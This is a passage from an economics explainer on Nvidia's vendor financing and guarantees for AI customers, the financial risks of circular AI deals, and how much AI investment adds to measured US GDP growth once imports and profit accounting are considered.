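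Suppose the lab's revenue falls short and it stops paying after two years. The cloud company still owes $14.4 billion and has to find other tenants. If newer chips have halved the rent by then, it collects $4.5 billion a year, spends $1 billion of that on power and other running costs, and has $10.5 billion for its lenders by the end of the fifth year. That leaves them $3.9 billion short even before interest, and the cloud company's shareholders lose their $6 billion. Nvidia writes off its $10 billion of shares but keeps the $15 billion of profit, so it still comes out ahead, which is why vendor financing tempts sellers with very high margins.

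If Nvidia had also guaranteed the loan, it would have to cover the lenders' $3.9 billion shortfall, which would leave it with about $1 billion of the $15 billion it had reported earlier.

### What Nvidia has promised and what it has paid

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia listed the partnership, which covered at least 10 gigawatts of computing, among the highlights of its next quarterly results. The companies never signed a binding contract for the $100 billion. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed instead to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round.

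The Anthropic deal of November 2025 is closer to the example above. Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's systems. At least half of that $30 billion therefore has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

In September 2025 Nvidia promised to pay, until April 2032, for any capacity that CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company, could not sell. The deal was initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026, and announced the next month that the two companies plan to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

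Nvidia has since made similar promises to other cloud companies. Under the agreements Nvidia described in its August filing with the securities regulator, a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity, typically for six years. If the cloud company finds a customer who will pay more, it can sell the capacity to that customer instead, and in some cases Nvidia then takes a share of the revenue. Nvidia in effect guarantees the cloud company a minimum income, which reassures lenders. These promises totaled $36 billion at the end of July, and Nvidia warned that it might not have enough use for the capacity if the cloud companies failed to sell it.

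Nvidia's largest promise concerns a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy plans to build data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments there, up to $105 billion, for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing. The guarantees take effect as each of the nine buildings opens, starting in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028. They shrink as OpenAI pays its rent and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, have the landlord look for another tenant or seek a sale of the site. OpenAI has agreed to repay certain losses, but might not be able to if it is bankrupt.

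In return, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's estimate that each generation of its chips installed there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At the margin Nvidia expects this quarter, that revenue would yield roughly $107 billion to $144 billion in gross profit, so the profit on one generation could cover the whole guarantee. The arrangement also deepens the supplier dependence described earlier, because OpenAI would have to put AMD's chips, or the ones it is designing with Broadcom, at other sites for up to 20 years.

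Nvidia's total guarantees reached $118 billion in October, up from $108.5 billion a quarter before, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio part stayed at $105 billion, so the rest rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

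| Arrangement | Amount | Has Nvidia paid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares it already owns | $99 billion in July | Yes, but the figure includes gains in their value |
| Shares it has agreed to buy | $25 billion in July | No; $18 billion falls due by January 2027, subject to conditions |
| Capacity it will rent if cloud companies cannot sell it | $36 billion in July | No; the commitments begin in fiscal 2028 |
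| Data centre leases it plans to pass to other companies | $20 billion in July | No; they should begin in fiscal 2028 or 2029 |
| Guarantees of customers' payments | $118 billion in October | No; only if a customer defaults |
| Funds that investment firms would raise for AI buildings and equipment | Over $500 billion | No; other investors' money, under preliminary agreements |

The sum of these rows would be large but meaningless. The last row in particular consists of August memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, which NVIDIA says are subject to definitive agreements.

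The shares already affect Nvidia's reported profit. Of the $99 billion, about $48 billion was in listed companies, about $48 billion in private ones and the rest in firms that finance data centres. When a private company raises money at a higher price, Nvidia marks up its stake and reports the increase as income. Gains on shares came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Net income includes these gains, so optimism about Nvidia's customers raises its earnings before those customers have earned a profit. Operating profit is the better measure of the chip business because it excludes them.

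### How trouble at one company could spread

Cautious lenders want investment-grade borrowers, whose credit ratings indicate a low risk of default. Nvidia told investors in August that it helps AI clouds and model makers because they have strong demand for computing but lack investment-grade borrowing capacity. It expects the hyperscalers to keep arranging their own sites. Some lenders evidently also see the other borrowers as weaker, since a Reuters investigation in October 2026 described lenders who wanted stronger guarantees.

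Guarantees protect those lenders by moving the risk to Nvidia. OpenAI is most likely to miss its rent in a slump, when Nvidia is also selling fewer chips and the shares it owns are falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the guarantor is weakest when it has to pay. Nvidia could probably absorb a default at the Ohio site, because its operations brought in $74 billion of cash in the six months to July and the payments would be spread over years. Several defaults during a collapse in orders would be much harder to absorb, because Nvidia has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers.

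Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarise the broadest count of such deals, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 circular transactions since 2023. The review covers the industry, not only Nvidia. Together, the transactions involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. That is about 68 cents of finance for each dollar of promised sales. Some reports have confused these totals. For example, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) gives $1.4 trillion in its headline as the size of the deals, when it is the amount that customers have promised to spend.

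The IMF is concerned that if a leading lab ran into trouble, the companies that had invested in it would lose expected revenue and the value of their stakes, and the debt behind the deals would become less safe because it depended on that revenue. Jason Wu, who co-wrote the summary, called this a "triple whammy". The IMF has become more worried over the year. In April it judged that the effect of a slowdown at firms relying on circular financing "appears modest currently", but by October it ranked an AI-driven fall in markets among its three main risks. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees between those two assessments.

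In late November, after share prices fell, the Bank of England also warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks. Circular deals can make a panic worse, because a lender that cannot tell which companies a failing lab owes money to has reason to lend less to all of them. The hyperscalers earn large profits from other businesses, so a lab or a specialised cloud company is more likely than they are to miss a payment first.

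None of these warnings is a forecast that AI revenue will fall short. If the labs' revenue grows fast enough to cover their contracts, the circular financing will cause no losses and the lenders will be repaid with interest.

### How long a chip can repay its loan

Lenders to a cloud company rely first on the tenant's contract and second on the chips. The loan's safety therefore depends partly on how long the chips keep earning a useful rent, and investors disagree sharply about that.

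Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay competitive for only two or three years. He said large technology companies were spreading the cost over five or six years and would understate their expenses by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The choice of period can turn a reported profit into a loss. In the earlier example, the cloud company has $30 billion of equipment. If it spreads the cost over six years, it charges $5 billion a year and makes a profit of about $1.1 billion in the first year. If it spreads the cost over three, it charges $10 billion a year and loses almost $4 billion in the first, although it has received the same cash.

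Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because the chips last that long in practice. Kress said the same month that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. But Huang had joked that March that once the newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even for free.

Both sides can be right, because a chip can be worth running even when its rent doesn't cover the loan that paid for it. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws a little over one kilowatt, so it uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, and it rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025. Suppose the chip and the equipment around it cost $50,000 and the owner borrowed 80% of that for five years at 8%. Principal and interest then average about $9,900 a year, or $1.13 an hour if the chip is never idle. If the rent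 fell by 80%, to 40 cents an hour, the owner would still run the chip, but the rent would not cover the loan payments.

Rents so far support Nvidia's side, as H100 rents rose in early 2026, more than three years after the chip came out. But that happened during a shortage, and lenders need to know what an old chip earns when chips are plentiful. The owner of a site with limited power may also replace a working H100 because a newer chip would earn several times as much from the same electricity.

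A long contract protects the lender from all this as long as the tenant pays. The age of the chips matters once a tenant defaults, which is most likely in a slump, when rents have probably fallen everywhere. Burry's complaint about profits is therefore mostly a problem for shareholders. Lenders have more reason to worry that a tenant could default when the chips have also lost value.

Nvidia may also take on some of this risk. Its August agreements with the investment firms let it offer limited "residual-value support", meaning that it would cover part of the loss if old equipment is worth less than expected. Nvidia knows more than any lender about its own future products, so making this promise would be good evidence that old chips keep their value. It would also weaken Nvidia's incentive to improve its chips, since every big improvement would lower the price of the old ones it had backed.

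### Nvidia's defence and the memory of Lucent

In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. It argued that its investments were small compared with its sales and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from others. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Huang made a broader argument that demand justifies the spending. He said that cost savings and extra revenue had already paid for the moves from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to generative AI, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were a new layer that would need further investment.

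The claim that Nvidia's investments are small relative to its sales was fair in 2025 but is weaker now. Nvidia put $0.9 billion into private companies in the six months to July 2025, or 1% of its sales. In the same months of 2026 it put in $31 billion, or 17%. Not all of that went to customers, and outsiders can't tell how much came back as orders. The investments could also have funded more than 17% of sales, because each dollar invested in a customer's shares can help that customer borrow two or three more.

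Nvidia's other arguments are stronger. Most of its data centre sales go to hyperscalers, which do not need its help to pay. It generally requires payment soon after delivery, although it has given some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year for large projects. Its rivals also finance their buyers. AMD offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI buys AMD's chips, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. If only Nvidia stopped financing its customers, some of them would turn to those companies, so total investment in the economy would fall by less than Nvidia's orders.

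Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that grew out of AT&T. In the late 1990s Lucent tried to win business from new telephone and internet companies by lending them money to buy its equipment. By 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to such loans, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless connections to offices. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend Winstar any more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Many other borrowers also failed, so Lucent lost both the loans and the customers. Its shares, which had peaked above $80, fell below $1 in 2002. In a separate matter, the US securities regulator later found that Lucent had improperly booked more than $1 billion of revenue in 2000.

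Nvidia is in a far stronger position than Lucent was. Lucent generated very little cash even when it was growing quickly, and many of the customers it lent to had hardly any revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have large and growing sales, and buyers are competing for computing capacity, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s carried no traffic. Nvidia also provides much of its support by buying shares in its customers, who cannot default on shares as they could on loans.

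Relative to sales, however, Nvidia's commitments are larger than Lucent's were. Nvidia's guarantees and promises to rent unsold capacity total about $154 billion, or 43% of its sales over the last four quarters, compared with about 24% for Lucent's loan commitments. The percentages do not represent equal risk, because Nvidia would pay only if customers defaulted or capacity went unsold, and then over many years. But its commitments now go well beyond the modest investments it defended in 2025.

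The aftermath could also be worse than in 2001. The fibre left unused then was still usable a decade later, and cheap capacity helped companies that came after the crash. The land, buildings and power lines at a site like the one in Ohio would also keep their value, but if a recovery took ten years, the chips would be obsolete long before it came.

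## How much AI investment adds to measured growth

Spending on GPUs adds the same amount to the investment measured in GDP whether Microsoft pays out of profits or a cloud company uses a loan guaranteed by Nvidia. Financing affects how long the spending can last, but how much the spending adds to growth in the meantime is an accounting question. Economists working from the same official data have estimated it at anywhere from 0.14 percentage points in one quarter to 92% of all growth in one half-year.

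### How a server enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, calculates it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

In the formula GDP = C + I + G + X − M, C is household spending. I is investment, which includes business spending on buildings, equipment, software and research, as well as new housing and changes in stocks of unsold goods. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because the other terms already include them. A company's invoice for servers doesn't separate the American part from the Taiwanese part, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts the whole amount as investment and then subtracts what came from abroad. An import therefore neither raises nor lowers GDP.

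If a US firm buys a $4 million server system and $3 million of the price pays for parts and assembly abroad, investment rises by $4 million, imports rise by $3 million and GDP rises by $1 million. That $1 million is what people and companies in the United States earn from the sale, for example by installing the system or selling it at a markup. Without the order, GDP would be $1 million lower, and most of the lost business would be in Asia.

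The import share for real AI hardware may be higher than in this example. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, estimate that about 90% of the high-tech equipment US companies buy comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia. At that share, the $4 million purchase would add only $400,000 to GDP. Their ratio divides imports of high-tech equipment by investment in it, so it will be somewhat too high if some of the imports go to households or are re-exported. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

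The import and the investment can be recorded in different quarters, which complicates the subtraction. If the system reaches a US warehouse in September and the buyer installs it in November, imports and stocks both rise by $3 million in the third quarter, and GDP doesn't change. In the fourth quarter, investment rises by $4 million, stocks fall by $3 million, and GDP rises by $1 million. An economist who tracks investment and imports but ignores stocks would find that the system took $3 million off GDP in the third quarter and added $4 million in the fourth. Several of the estimates below ignore stocks in this way.

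The hyperscalers' capital expenditure also differs from I, the investment component of GDP. Some of it goes to data centres in other countries and some to land, which GDP excludes because it is not produced. As The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* points out, BEA also counts research and development as investment, while companies normally treat it as a running cost. A good part of the spending has little to do with AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, and much of the rest was warehouses and logistics. Economists therefore usually start from BEA's own categories, none of which is called AI.

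### What a growth contribution is

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers are 1% of GDP and real spending on them rises 10% while everything else stays the same, they add 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth. BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that quarter's pace for a year, so quarterly changes must be multiplied by about four.

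Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use this formula, with a small correction for compounding:

contribution ≈ 4 × (spending ÷ GDP in the previous quarter) × (growth in real spending over the quarter, in %)

Their data show businesses buying computers at an annual rate of $325 billion in late 2025 and $384 billion in early 2026, an increase of 18% in three months. GDP was a little over $31 trillion, so computers were about 1.04% of it, and their annualized contribution to growth was 4 × 0.0104 × 18, or 0.75 points. Soto and colleagues report 0.59 because BEA removes price changes before it calculates growth. Their figure implies that the quantity of computing equipment rose only about 14%. South Korean export prices for memory chips rose 11% between December and March, which is consistent with higher prices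 accounting for the rest.

Percentage points are a safer way to compare estimates of AI's contribution than shares of total growth, which headlines usually report. A share is misleading when total growth is small. In the last quarter of 2025, the categories in the Federal Reserve note added 0.75 points before subtracting imports, while a federal government shutdown pulled down other parts of GDP. BEA's estimate of GDP growth for that quarter was then 0.5%, so the share was 150%. BEA has since cut its estimate to 0.2%, which would make the share 375% if the investment figures stayed the same.

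### Estimates that leave imports in

The most quoted figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. BEA's figures at the time showed GDP shrinking by 0.6% in the first quarter and growing by 3.8% in the second (repeated in Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*). Growth therefore averaged 1.6%, and 92% of that is about 1.5 percentage points.

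Furman's figure probably overstates the role of AI. His categories are broad, and Knightley (2026) notes in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that information processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Furman also didn't subtract imports, and companies imported a lot of computers in early 2025, before new tariffs took effect. BEA has since revised growth in those two quarters to 0.1% and 4%, an average of about 2%, which would lower the share to about 72% even if the figures for technology investment had not changed. Furman himself didn't think growth would have been close to zero without the boom. He guessed that lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up about half of the loss.

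In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), the St. Louis Fed economists Rubinton and Patro add research and development and data centre construction to Furman's two categories, according to the Richmond Fed. They cover the first three quarters of 2025, for which CFO Dive gives an AI contribution of 0.97 percentage points, very probably their result. This is a third lower than Furman's figure, despite the extra categories, because software investment was weak in the third quarter. GDP growth was strong that quarter, at 4.3% in BEA's first estimate. Growth averaged about 2.5% over the three quarters, so 0.97 points is 39% of it. Most of the fall from 92% to 39% therefore comes from adding the third quarter.

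The pattern continued in 2026. In BEA's first estimate for January to March, information processing equipment added 0.8 percentage points to growth and software added nearly 0.6, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026). Together they made up about 70% of the quarter's growth, again before subtracting imports.

### What is left after imports

Soto and colleagues add up the contributions from software, computers, data centre buildings and power facilities, then subtract net imports of computers and their parts. The table shows the results for the boom so far, in percentage points, from the data file the Federal Reserve published with the note. The total column is the sum of the other four.

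| Quarter | Software | Data centres and power | Computers | Computer trade | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

In the first and fourth quarters of 2025, imports cancelled the whole gain from computers. The net contribution averaged 0.56 points over the five quarters, with 0.35 from software, 0.16 from computers after trade, and 0.05 from data centres and power. More than half therefore came from software, the category least connected to Nvidia, and some of the software contribution isn't connected to AI either.

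The correct figures for the last row are 0.73 points out of 2.1% growth, a share of 35%. Axios reported these figures, but Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* cited the same note for 0.63 points out of 1.6%. The note's appendix lists the items in the sum, and the data file gives 0.53 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.73. No selection of those items produces 0.63. The 1.6% was BEA's estimate in late May, according to the Washington Examiner's *First-quarter GDP growth revised down to 1.6% rate* (2026). The next release, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), raised it to 2.1%, mainly because imports had been lower than BEA thought. The 0.63 may well come from running the formula on the May data, which had higher imports, but that is a guess. BEA raised the quarter's growth again in September, to 2.5%, so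 the share is now probably nearer 30%.

Even 0.73 may be too high, because Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the computer imports. To exclude laptops bought by households, which are not business investment, they multiply the import figure by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods, and do the same for exports. That share is around 60%, which is probably too low, because laptops are a small part of the recent rise in computer imports and servers are almost entirely capital goods. If all computer imports were counted, they would subtract about 0.75 points in early 2026 instead of 0.45, and the total would fall to about 0.4. The total for late 2025 would be about −0.3.

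BEA's "final sales of computers" series offers a rough check. It counts purchases by households and government as well as businesses, and subtracts net imports in full. The St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) lists the contribution of these sales as −0.31 percentage points in late 2025 and −0.09 in early 2026. Soto and colleagues' figures for computers after trade are −0.04 and 0.14, so the official series supports a larger subtraction for imports.

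A negative contribution still shouldn't be taken literally, because neither calculation includes inventories. Some of the computers that arrived in late 2025 were probably waiting in warehouses, and BEA's series rose to 0.37 points in the second quarter of 2026, when companies may have been installing them. The series averaged 0.12 points over the five quarters to June 2026. That small figure is probably the best single estimate of what computer hardware adds to US growth after subtracting imports. Other economists who subtracted AI hardware imports for the first three quarters of 2025 reportedly found a total contribution of 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with 0.64 in the Federal Reserve data for the same months.

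AI investment's share of GDP growth depends on how that investment is defined. Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, applied three definitions to the year to the second quarter of 2026. Information processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50% of GDP growth. Counting only computers and software reduced the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered it to 36%. GDP grew about 2.1% over that year according to the data he used, so the three shares equal roughly 1.05, 0.9 and 0.75 percentage points of growth. BEA has since revised growth in the first half of 2026 upward, so the shares would be lower now.

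His subtraction is smaller than a 90% import share might suggest, and his choice of price index may explain part of this. To estimate real imports, he divided their dollar value by producer prices for electronic components, which have risen steeply. If component prices rose faster than the prices of finished servers, this method understates the growth in imports.

### Spending that was already growing

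Companies bought computers and software long before the AI boom, and BEA doesn't record which purchases are for AI. Knightley assumes that most of the recent increase is for AI. He concedes that this slightly overstates AI's contribution, and estimates it at "around a third" of growth.

The Federal Reserve data can be used to test that assumption because they start in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out on 30 November of that year. Over 2022 the same categories, net of the same imports, added an average of 0.34 points, and almost none of that can have come from the generative AI boom. The average was 0.26 points from 2022 to 2024 and 0.56 in the five quarters after that. The difference suggests that the boom has added about 0.3 points to the annual growth rate, a little over half of what the net estimates appear to show.

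That number could be too low. Companies were still buying a lot of software in 2022 after the pandemic, and without AI this spending might have faded. Soto and colleagues warn that this kind of baseline gets less reliable the further it is extended beyond the years it is based on. But S&P Global gets a similar result with a much longer baseline. It estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, power, computing equipment, software and research had kept to its 2011–2022 trend. That gap built up over two and a half years, before most of the 2026 boom, and amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

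| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports taken off? | Points | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | No | about 1.5 | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centres | No | 0.97 | about 39% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to mid-2026 | Information processing equipment, software, data centres | No | about 1.05 | 50% |
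| Knightley, core | Year to mid-2026 | Computers, software | No | about 0.9 | 44% |
| Knightley, net | Year to mid-2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | about 0.75 | 36% |
| Soto and colleagues | Late 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power | In part | 0.14 | 28% |
| Soto and colleagues | Early 2026 | The same | In part | 0.73 | 35% |

The estimates in the points column vary much less than you would expect from the debate over AI and growth. Apart from Furman's figure, the estimates that don't subtract imports are close to 1 percentage point, and those that do average somewhere between half and three quarters of a point. Furman's 92% is an outlier mainly because he divided by total growth in a half-year when growth was very weak.

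### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's first estimate of growth for July to September 2026, published on 29 October, was 3.4%. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, while housing investment fell. On 25 November, BEA raised its growth estimate to 4.3%, compared with 2.2% in the previous quarter.

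News reports gave AI some of the credit for the revision. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed it to consumer spending and stronger business investment "fueled by the AI buildout and software investment". According to BEA's explanation, reported in IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the change in investment, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. If prices rose less than BEA had assumed, the same dollars bought more software, so real investment goes up even though nobody spent more. For the whole economy, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised current-dollar growth up by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, and real growth up by 0.9 points, so lower estimated inflation accounts for about a third of the revision to real growth.

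According to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, equipment contributed 8.2 points and intellectual property (mostly software and research) 5.2 points to the 16.1% growth in business investment. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so these contributions equal about 1.2 and 0.7 points of GDP growth. Software alone contributed about 0.5 points.

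The trade figure in the same report, −3.21 points, does refer to GDP. Imports account for about 2.6 points of the drag and falling exports for the rest. BEA reports that consumer spending and private fixed investment, which make up about 86% of GDP, together rose 5.8%, so they contributed about 5 points. Subtracting the trade drag leaves 1.8. The remaining 2.5 points of GDP growth have to come from government spending and inventories. Government is only about a sixth of the economy, so inventories probably supplied around 2 points.

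That agrees with Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), where the economist James Hamilton judged from the first estimate that inventories were the main difference from the previous quarter. Hamilton also thought that AI's net contribution was modest, since much of the spending went on imports. Some of those inventories may be servers on their way to data centres, which would move into equipment investment over the next few quarters. BEA doesn't publish inventories of AI hardware separately, so the number of servers among them is unknown.

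AI's contribution to growth in the quarter can be roughly estimated from investment in equipment and software. Information processing equipment is a little over 2% of GDP, so its 37.4% growth added about 0.75 points. Software added 0.5 points, for a total of about 1.25 before subtracting imports. If nine tenths of the equipment was imported, the total falls to a little under 0.6 points, nearly all of it from software and some of it due to software prices. Consumer spending, which rose 4.2%, contributed about 2.9 points. AI investment was therefore a minor part of measured growth, at least in this quarter, and Saravelos's 2025 warning that the economy would be near recession without technology spending does not apply to it.

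### Where Nvidia's profit is recorded

All of these net estimates count imported servers as foreign production, which is largely wrong for Nvidia servers. About $75 of every $100 Nvidia receives is gross margin, which it earns by designing chips and software, mainly in the United States.

Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them, so statisticians call it a factoryless goods producer. GDP is meant to include what producers based in a country earn from production, so the margin on a chip belongs in US GDP if Nvidia's American company earns it, even if the chip is made in Taiwan. How that margin enters US GDP depends on the route the chip takes. The table follows one chip that costs $25 to make and ends up in a US data centre.

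| Route | Investment | Imports | Exports | US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's US company imports the chip for $25 and sells it to a US buyer for $100 | 100 | 25 | 0 | +75 |
| Nvidia's US company sells the chip to a server maker in Taiwan or Mexico, which ships the server to a US buyer | 100 | 100 | 75 | +75 |
| A foreign subsidiary of Nvidia owns the rights to the design and makes the same sale | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

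In the second route, the customs value of the server includes the full $100 for the chip. Nvidia buys the chip for $25 and sells it for $100 without the chip entering the United States in between. This is called merchanting, and international rules count the $75 difference as a US export. In the third route, a foreign subsidiary earns the profit. The United States receives it as income on a foreign investment, which counts towards gross national income but not GDP. If the subsidiary pays its American parent a licence fee for the design, that fee counts as an export of services and adds some of the $75 back to GDP.

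Measured US output differs by $75 across the rows, even though the chip, the factory and the engineers are the same in each. Moving all the manufacturing to Arizona would add at most $25.

The second route is probably common, since so many AI servers are made in Taiwan and Mexico. When a server takes this route, Soto and colleagues subtract it as a computer import but leave out the matching $75, which would appear under merchanting or licence fees. Knightley's subtraction has the same problem. Both net estimates could therefore understate what AI hardware adds to US GDP, possibly by a lot.

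Nvidia's operating profit rose from $36.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $77.5 billion a year later. The increase of $41.5 billion a quarter equals $166 billion a year, or about 0.5% of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. If all of it counted as US production, it would account for half a point of the past year's growth in current dollars, about as much as the entire net contribution in the Federal Reserve data. It would add nothing if all of it counted as foreign production.

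The half point should not be added to the other estimates. They already include part of it, because a chip that takes the first route enters imports at only $25. Some of the profit also comes from higher prices, which real growth excludes, and some comes from chips Nvidia sold to customers outside the United States.

Nvidia's tax disclosures favour the first two routes. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, the company classed $29.5 billion of its $33.8 billion of pre-tax income, or about 87%, as domestic. Tax reporting and the national accounts follow different rules, but this suggests that most of Nvidia's profit is probably counted in US GDP.

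Comparing GDP with gross domestic income is one way to check whether BEA is missing these profits on the spending side. Gross domestic income is the total of incomes in the economy, including wages and company profits, and in principle it equals GDP. If Nvidia's American company reported the profit but BEA missed the matching export, domestic income would grow faster than GDP. Domestic income grew 2.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.4% in the third, while GDP grew 2.2% and 4.3%. These gaps of 0.1 percentage points are in the expected direction, but they are only weak evidence because errors elsewhere in the accounts often cause larger ones.

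If GDP includes Nvidia's profit, the company's direct contribution to US growth is larger than the net estimates show, but very little of it goes to wages. Nvidia employs only around 40,000 people worldwide, and an extra $166 billion of annual profit goes mostly to the company and its shareholders. It affects other Americans chiefly through what those shareholders spend and what Nvidia invests. If the extra profit disappeared, GDP growth could fall by half a percentage point with hardly any direct loss of jobs.

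### A separate set of accounts for AI

Much of the disagreement would disappear if BEA tracked AI directly. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a policy brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, McKelvey (2026) proposes that statistics agencies start building satellite accounts for AI. A satellite account collects the transactions related to one subject from across the national accounts, without changing GDP itself. BEA already produces one for travel and tourism, where spending is spread across airlines, hotels and restaurants.

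The brief treats AI as one sector and estimates that its output was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of US GDP. This figure measures the production of AI, while most of the estimates above measure investment in the capacity to produce it. The difference affects how long the boom can support growth, because a finished data centre can go on producing services for years after investment has stopped rising. GDP shows that output poorly because it directly counts only sales to households, governments and foreigners. When a bank pays for an AI coding assistant, the payment is a cost of producing banking services, and BEA does not count it again as final output.

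McKelvey also finds that AI output grew by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The growth came from more data centres, more efficient chips and, above all, better algorithms, which let the same chips do far more. The adjustment follows ordinary practice, since BEA already counts a faster computer as more output, but it gives strange results when applied to a whole sector growing this fast. A sector with 0.8% of GDP that grows 2,600% would contribute about 21 percentage points on the simple formula of share times growth, in an economy that grew about 2%. BEA's actual formula would give less, because it averages the prices of both years and the price of a given amount of AI work is falling very fast. TheGDP figure would still not reflect most people's incomes, which is a good argument for publishing the quality-adjusted measure alongside GDP and not inside it.

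Satellite accounts could settle some of these disputes by separating AI servers from office computers and matching imports with the investment they belong to. Recording Nvidia's profit properly would be harder, because BEA would need to know which of the company's legal entities sells each chip and what price the entities charge each other. Nvidia reports its sales by market but does not publish those details.

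## Effects the growth figures leave out

Even perfect accounts of AI spending would not show what the same money, workers and electricity would otherwise have produced. AI has also affected consumer spending by helping to raise share prices. Households that own shares have become richer, and some spend more as a result, which the accounts record as ordinary consumer spending.

### Why a growth contribution is not a counterfactual

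Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 when information processing equipment and software are excluded. The calculation assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without them.

Suppose a contractor in Phoenix builds a data centre for $100 million. Without that job, some of its crews would have built $60 million of apartments and clinics, and the others would have had no work. The accounts credit data centres with $100 million, but the boom raised output by only $40 million. If all the crews would have been idle, the two figures would be the same. So the effect of the boom on growth is roughly

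measured contribution, net of imports + other spending it causes − spending it displaces

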